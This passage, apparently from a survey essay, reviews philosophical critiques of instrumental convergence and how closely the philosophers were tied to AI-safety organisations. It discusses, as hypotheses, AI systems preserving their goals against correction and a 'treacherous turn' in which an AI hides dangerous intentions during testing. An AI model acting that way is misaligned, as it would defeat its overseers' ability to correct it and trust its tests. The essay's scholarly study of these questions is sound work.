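For agents that do have definite goals, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) asks in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* what it means for an action to promote a goal. He compares Bostrom's thesis with older arguments in ethics. John Rawls, for example, held that some goods are worth wanting whatever else a person wants. He used this idea to defend principles of justice, while Bostrom drew an alarming conclusion from it.

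Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

He accepts the first step and argues that the second is false on both of the main theories of promotion.

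On the probabilistic theory, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be in some baseline case. If the baseline is the agent doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant whom the university will reject if he contacts it again.

We might instead compare the chance of success after the action with the chance before it. Sharadin imagines Artie, an academic who wants tenure. There is an 88 percent chance that Artie will publish regularly, which would give him a 95 percent chance of tenure. There is a 10 percent chance that he will publish sporadically, which would give him a 75 percent chance, and a 2 percent chance that he will never publish, which would give him a 0.1 percent chance. His overall chance of tenure is therefore about 91 percent. If he decides to publish sporadically, it falls to 75 percent. By this standard,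 publishing sporadically works against his goal, although it gives him a far better chance than not publishing at all.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. He shows that leaving out the comparison can mislead, using the example of a man named Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably do better by eating people than by eating poison, but this gives us no reason to fear him unless those are his only choices.

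For nearly any goal an AI might have, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but few agents will ever face that choice. The worrying claim is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and that is false for many goals. If Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars serves him no better than one dollar.

On the fit-based theory, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal. A person who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal each time they count a grain. Buying land or electricity doesn't add to the count, so it doesn't promote the goal unless the goal includes owning such things.

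This theory is a poor test of Bostrom's argument because, used alone, it excludes too many means. When a man buys a train ticket to visit his sister, the purchase is a standard example of a means, but it doesn't make the world more like one in which he is with her. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the theory usually combine it with probability. Once they do, buying electricity may promote the buyer's goal, depending again on which alternative we compare the purchase with.

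Defenders of convergence have a better reply when a goal is open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin objects that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are open-ended. Sharadin also argues that even for those that are, Goal Realization doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, because trying to gain extreme resources is harder and riskier than trying to gain moderate ones.

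But his theory doesn't fit such goals well, because it measures how likely a goal is to be achieved, and "as many digits as possible" has no set point at which it is achieved. To predict what an AI with such a goal will choose, we need to know how much it values each result as well as how likely each result is. The same is true of the AI that could make a million paperclips by ordinary means or risk them for a billion.

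A defender could also insist that extra resources almost always help a little. If Sharadin had a million dollars, he could drop one down a drain and still buy his gum. That gives him a reason to acquire more money, but a very weak one. Sharadin thinks the same is probably true of any such reasons that exist, so this reply would help the defender little.

The practical part of Sharadin's argument was not new, and he credits similar points to Grace's 2022 essay, a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo and two colleagues, and a 2019 report by Eric Drexler. His own contribution is to connect the dispute with theories of promotion, which explains why "resources promote almost any goal" can sound obviously true without supporting a forecast.

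### May a rational agent drop its goal?

Goal preservation had seemed one of the safest entries on Bostrom's list. Even Gallow, who rejected most of the others, found a bias towards keeping one's desires. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is about having good reasons for the ends themselves. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

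1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed at it by abandoning it.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, it no longer has to take any means to it.
4. So at no time does the agent neglect a required means to a goal it has.
5. So abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality.

In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. She stops painting on the second day, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall.

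A critic on the LessWrong forum replied that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal. Her mistake is neglecting a necessary means, and she can make it before anything has gone wrong. Likewise, a man who wants to catch an early train but refuses to set his alarm is already irrational at bedtime.

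Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They agree about the alarm, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The man will still want his train when he misses it, whereas Marian will no longer want a blue wall when she doesn't get one. The critic can fairly ask why this matters on the first day, when she wants a blue wall and not just to avoid disappointment.

To illustrate the exception, suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days. It can keep its goal, or change it after the first day and make ten cakes a day instead. The table shows how many successes the machine counts.

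| How the machine judges the future | Keeps its goal | Changes to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 100 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 100 | 100 |
| By today's results alone | 10 | 10 |

Only the machine that judges all ten days by its present goal has a reason to prevent the change. The machine in the second row has no reason to resist changing to cakes, but it would have a strong reason to adopt a goal that it could satisfy a thousand times a day. The machine in the third row must be extremely short-sighted, because if it looked just two days ahead, it would compare 20 paperclips with 10 and keep its goal.

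Several commenters on Southan's LessWrong post, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, thought he must be assuming one of the last two machines. He denied this. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant if it happens when the agent no longer has that goal.

Some human wants are like this. A smoker who wants a cigarette may gladly take a pill that removes the craving. But a mother who wants her daughter to be safe will not take a pill that makes her stop caring if her daughter would then be in danger. The argument seems right about wants like the smoker's, but it fails for wants like the mother's, which are about what happens in the world whether or not she still cares. The goals in Bostrom's examples, such as making paperclips, are usually like the mother's.

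Southan also agreed that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely. He wrote that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and denied only that abandoning it is irrational. The forecast therefore largely holds, because an AI that chooses whatever best serves its present goal will usually protect that goal, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational.

One commenter argued that people will probably build AI systems with preferences like the mother's, because humans have them, current models seem to have them, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. Southan found this plausible but replied that the argument depends on facts about AI systems, while the convergence thesis should apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

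A commenter thought that insiders had already made the timing argument, in a theorem from a paper on self-modification by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and two colleagues. According to the commenter, they concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current goal. The theorem itself is about "hedonistic" agents, which do modify themselves. Southan answered that his argument was not about such agents and did not predict that any AI would change its goals. Everitt and his colleagues asked how certain agents behave, whereas Southan asked what rationality forbids. The insiders' condition, that the agent judges the future by its current goal, is more useful for predicting whether an AI will let people change its goals.

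A goal like the smoker's, which its holder doesn't mind losing, could still be valuable in an AI because the machine would have less reason to resist correction. Southan thinks such goals are possible in principle but said he had not considered how to build them. The commenter replied that researchers had tried to describe an AI that is indifferent to being changed or shut down, but had not yet found a satisfactory mathematical formula for one.

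## How independent were the philosophers from the insiders?

Southan, Ward and Semler published their paper on goal preservation in a philosophy journal, but it came out of organisations close to AI safety. Southan, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Rhyss, wrote there that the paper grew from a project of the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute. All three belonged to a reading group led by Adam Bales. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard AI as one of the greatest risks to humanity.

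Such ties affect how much weight to give agreement between philosophers and insiders. If Gallow found the same gap as Grace without any contact with her field, that would be some evidence that the gap is real, but his agreement would add less if he had heard her objections from colleagues. The logic of the argument is the same either way, but readers who can't check it often rely on agreement between experts.

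### Where the philosophers worked

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, supported two of the main papers. Gallow wrote his on a fellowship there in 2023, and Sharadin wrote most of his as a fellow there. The Center's website described Gallow's project as using decision theory to investigate instrumental convergence, so the Center knew which idea he was testing.

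Gallow thanks ten other fellows for their help. Five of them have also written work that bears on the thesis: Sharadin, Elliott Thornley, Simon Goldstein, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini wrote the survey of arguments for catastrophe with Bales. Gallow posted his draft on the Alignment Forum to get comments from people in the field. He also presented the work at EAGx Melbourne, an effective altruism conference, and to academic audiences.

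The Global Priorities Institute brought together another overlapping group. According to its *History of GPI*, the institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to study questions that matter for doing the most good, and closed at the end of July 2025. The history lists Bales, Tarsney, Thornley and Thorstad as staff. Thorstad gave Vanderbilt University as his affiliation when he published his 2024 paper in the institute's series. The series was also open to outside authors, so publishing there would alone be weak evidence of a connection to the institute, but Thorstad had been on its staff. The history doesn't name the institute's funders or give a reason for its closure.

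Several of the philosophers had also reviewed Carlsmith's report before they published on convergence. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked for the reviews and published twelve of them, some with his replies. The reviewers included Thorstad, Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, along with insiders such as Soares and Garfinkel.

Tarsney's review was fairly close to Carlsmith's view. Tarsney gave the six premises probabilities of 55, 80, 50, 40, 50 and 80 percent, which multiply to about 3.5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's original 5 percent. Thorstad was much more sceptical. He later co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 book with a chapter that gives a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument. The premises Thorstad criticises in his 2026 paper come from that chapter.

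Some philosophers wrote with insiders. Levinstein and Soares published a paper on decision theory in 2020, three years before Levinstein and Rushing recommended agnosticism about whether AI would seek control. Bales and Richard Ngo wrote a chapter on deceit and power for the book Thorstad co-edited.

Most of these philosophers still count as outsiders because they write mainly for other academics, though nearly all of them had some connection to the subject before they began writing about it. Thornley is a borderline case because he also designs AI systems meant not to resist shutdown and has contributed to a technical AI safety conference.

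### What they cited

The reference lists show which insider work the philosophers used. For five of the main papers, the record is as follows.

| Insider work | Gallow | Thorstad 2024 | Thorstad 2026 | Tarsney | Sharadin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues' theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
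| Turner and Tadepalli's theorems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Krakovna and Kramar's theorem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grace's counterarguments | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Turner's essays questioning his own theorems | No | No | No | No | No |

The philosophers mostly cited insiders who defended the thesis or tried to prove it, and rarely cited insiders who criticised it. Eleven of the 25 works in Gallow's list are by Bostrom, Omohundro or people in AI safety, and none of the eleven is a criticism of the thesis. Both of Thorstad's lists include Grace, but only for her surveys of AI researchers. None of the five lists includes Garfinkel's talks, Ngo's 2020 essay, or Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments.

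Timing explains few of these gaps. Gallow's paper appeared in the same year as Turner's statement of regret, but Turner had published his essay on reward in 2022. Thorstad and Tarsney had time to cite both the statement and the essay.

The insiders' criticisms were mostly in blog posts, interviews and forum comments, which academics cite less readily than papers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tarsney cites Thornley's Alignment Forum post on coherence and a web page by Yudkowsky. Philosophers attacking a thesis also need to cite its best defenders more than its other critics. A reader who knew the debate only from these lists could easily conclude that insiders had produced the theorems and only philosophers had raised doubts.

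Citations alone don't show which works an author knew of or read closely. In his 2026 paper, for example, Thorstad lists theorems that build on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He includes a 2020 handbook chapter that Cody Turner, a different author, wrote with Susan Schneider about people merging with AI.

Sharadin's list shows that at least one of the Center's fellows knew Grace's essay. Gallow thanks Sharadin for conversations, so Gallow may have heard of it too. But Sharadin finished his paper after Gallow's had appeared and revised it for three referees, so he may have come across the essay only after those conversations.

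### How insiders responded

Insiders were quicker to reply to the philosophers than to cite them. Forum readers argued with Gallow about how he sampled Sia's desires, and Shah replied to Thornley's post on coherence. Southan's announcement got no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he argued at length in the LessWrong comments on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*.

Part of that argument was about whether his paper assumed moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Southan said it did not. He granted that an agent that thinks an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to adopt goals that would later lead it to bring about that outcome. But the convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so its defenders can't use this reason to support goal preservation.

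Among the insiders, the philosophers most clearly influenced Carlsmith, who credited Thorstad and Gallow in his revised account of when a takeover would be rational. He told a reader that he had added citations on the point and welcomed criticism from academics outside the field. The philosophers' work had evidently reached the people it was about, but it was not the only influence on the revision, because Carlsmith also credited Garfinkel, an insider.

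### Outside critics before 2023

Academics and AI researchers outside the AI safety community had criticized the case for catastrophe long before the fellowship at the Center. Thorstad cited three such works when he raised the wise fool problem in 2024, but he cited none of them in 2026.

The earliest is Richard Loosemore's 2014 conference paper about a "maverick nanny". Loosemore examined a story in which people ask an AI to make them happy and it forces them all onto a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine clever enough to carry out this plan would also be clever enough to see that nobody had meant it. Thorstad uses a conversation with GPT-4o to make a similar point about a real system. Both arguments have the same weakness, since a machine may understand what people meant without caring about it.

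Ben Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI himself. In *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, he agreed that superintelligence was possible and might follow soon after human-level AI. He objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that disaster was possible but often wrote as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought they attributed to AI in general dangers that were specific to machines built to maximise a reward. As an alternative, he discussed a view of intelligence as open-ended, in which a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier goals as it interacts with the world.

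Goertzel's first objection resembles Thorstad's demand for an argument that catastrophe is probable, and his second anticipates Turner's doubts about reward maximisers. Goertzel also wrote that none of the early theorems from Yudkowsky's institute yet had any particular implications for the practical world. But he was not a complete outsider, since he and Bostrom had organised a conference together at Oxford in 2012.

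The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will outgrow human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If so, the two claims can't be combined into one valid argument. A defender can reply that instrumental intelligence alone might be enough to take control. Müller, too, had worked with Bostrom, on a survey of AI experts published in 2016.

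John Danaher, a law lecturer at the National University of Ireland in Galway, wrote a series of posts about Bostrom's book in 2014. The post on instrumental convergence, which appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is mostly exposition, and he said it contained little criticism. He raised one worry about Bostrom's example of an agent that changes its final goals to win the trust of partners. Danaher thought the agent would more likely keep its old goals and only pretend to have changed them. He added that if final goals really were so easy to alter, Bostrom's argument for doom would be weaker, because it seemed to need stable goals.

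Danaher had a stronger objection to what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during testing and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. He argued that if we take this possibility seriously enough, no amount of good behaviour can reassure us, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its intentions. He developed the point in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, a paper in *Minds and Machines* that compared Bostrom's reasoning with that of religious philosophers who hold that God may permit evil for reasons humans can't detect.

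The strength of this objection depends on how well a dangerous AI could hide. Suppose we think an AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a safe AI always passes our tests. If a dangerous AI always passes too, the probability stays at 20 percent however many tests we run. But if a dangerous AI has an independent 50 percent chance of failing each test, the probability falls to about 11 percent after one pass and below 1 percent after five. So Bostrom can keep his warning and still treat test results as evidence, provided that some tests are hard for a dangerous AI to pass.

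These critics attacked the whole case for catastrophe and mostly did not examine the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. The philosophers who wrote from 2023 onwards were therefore not the first academics to object, but they were more precise about convergence.

### Rediscovery, influence and selection

Gallow's example of the billionaire closely resembles Grace's remark about romance and ruling the universe, but the documents don't show whether Gallow had read her. Grace and Gallow could each have started from the drawbacks that Bostrom mentioned in 2012, which would explain the resemblance at least as well as borrowing.

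Thorstad's Dreamland seems more likely to be a rediscovery. Ofer had presented the security camera example only in forum discussions, and the two constructions have little in common. Anyone who asks what counts as a separate state in the theorem is likely to find the weakness they both show.

The philosophers influenced one another, so we shouldn't treat their papers as independent evidence against the thesis. Thorstad described his 2026 paper as supporting and extending Gallow's insight that strong conclusions about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about the agent. Tarsney set out to answer Gallow and Thorstad, and thanked Thorstad, Sharadin, Bales and Thornley for comments.

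The conclusions show little sign that funding softened the criticism. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, had co-written a 2023 overview of AI risks that Tarsney lists among the works sympathetic to power as a convergent goal. Yet Sharadin concluded that arguments from instrumental convergence needn't scare us, and Gallow found that the thesis gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction.

Thorstad's two versions give a more ambiguous hint. He added only in 2026, after the institute had closed, that doubts about AI risk might weaken the case for longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and make work on poverty and global health more attractive by comparison. But the institute's publication list includes his earlier papers against the enormous value that some longtermists place on reducing existential risk, so the institute had not kept him from criticising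 views that its other researchers defended.

Shared venues probably made the criticism better informed. Thorstad could build Dreamland only because he had worked through Turner and colleagues' definition of a copy, and forum readers gave Gallow detailed objections to his assumptions before he published. The same venues also affected who took part, since a philosopher who thought the whole subject foolish would be unlikely to apply for a fellowship in AI safety or spend months on a theorem about Markov decision processes. The papers therefore show what philosophers concluded once they took the thesis seriously, but are poor evidence of what the profession as a whole would say.
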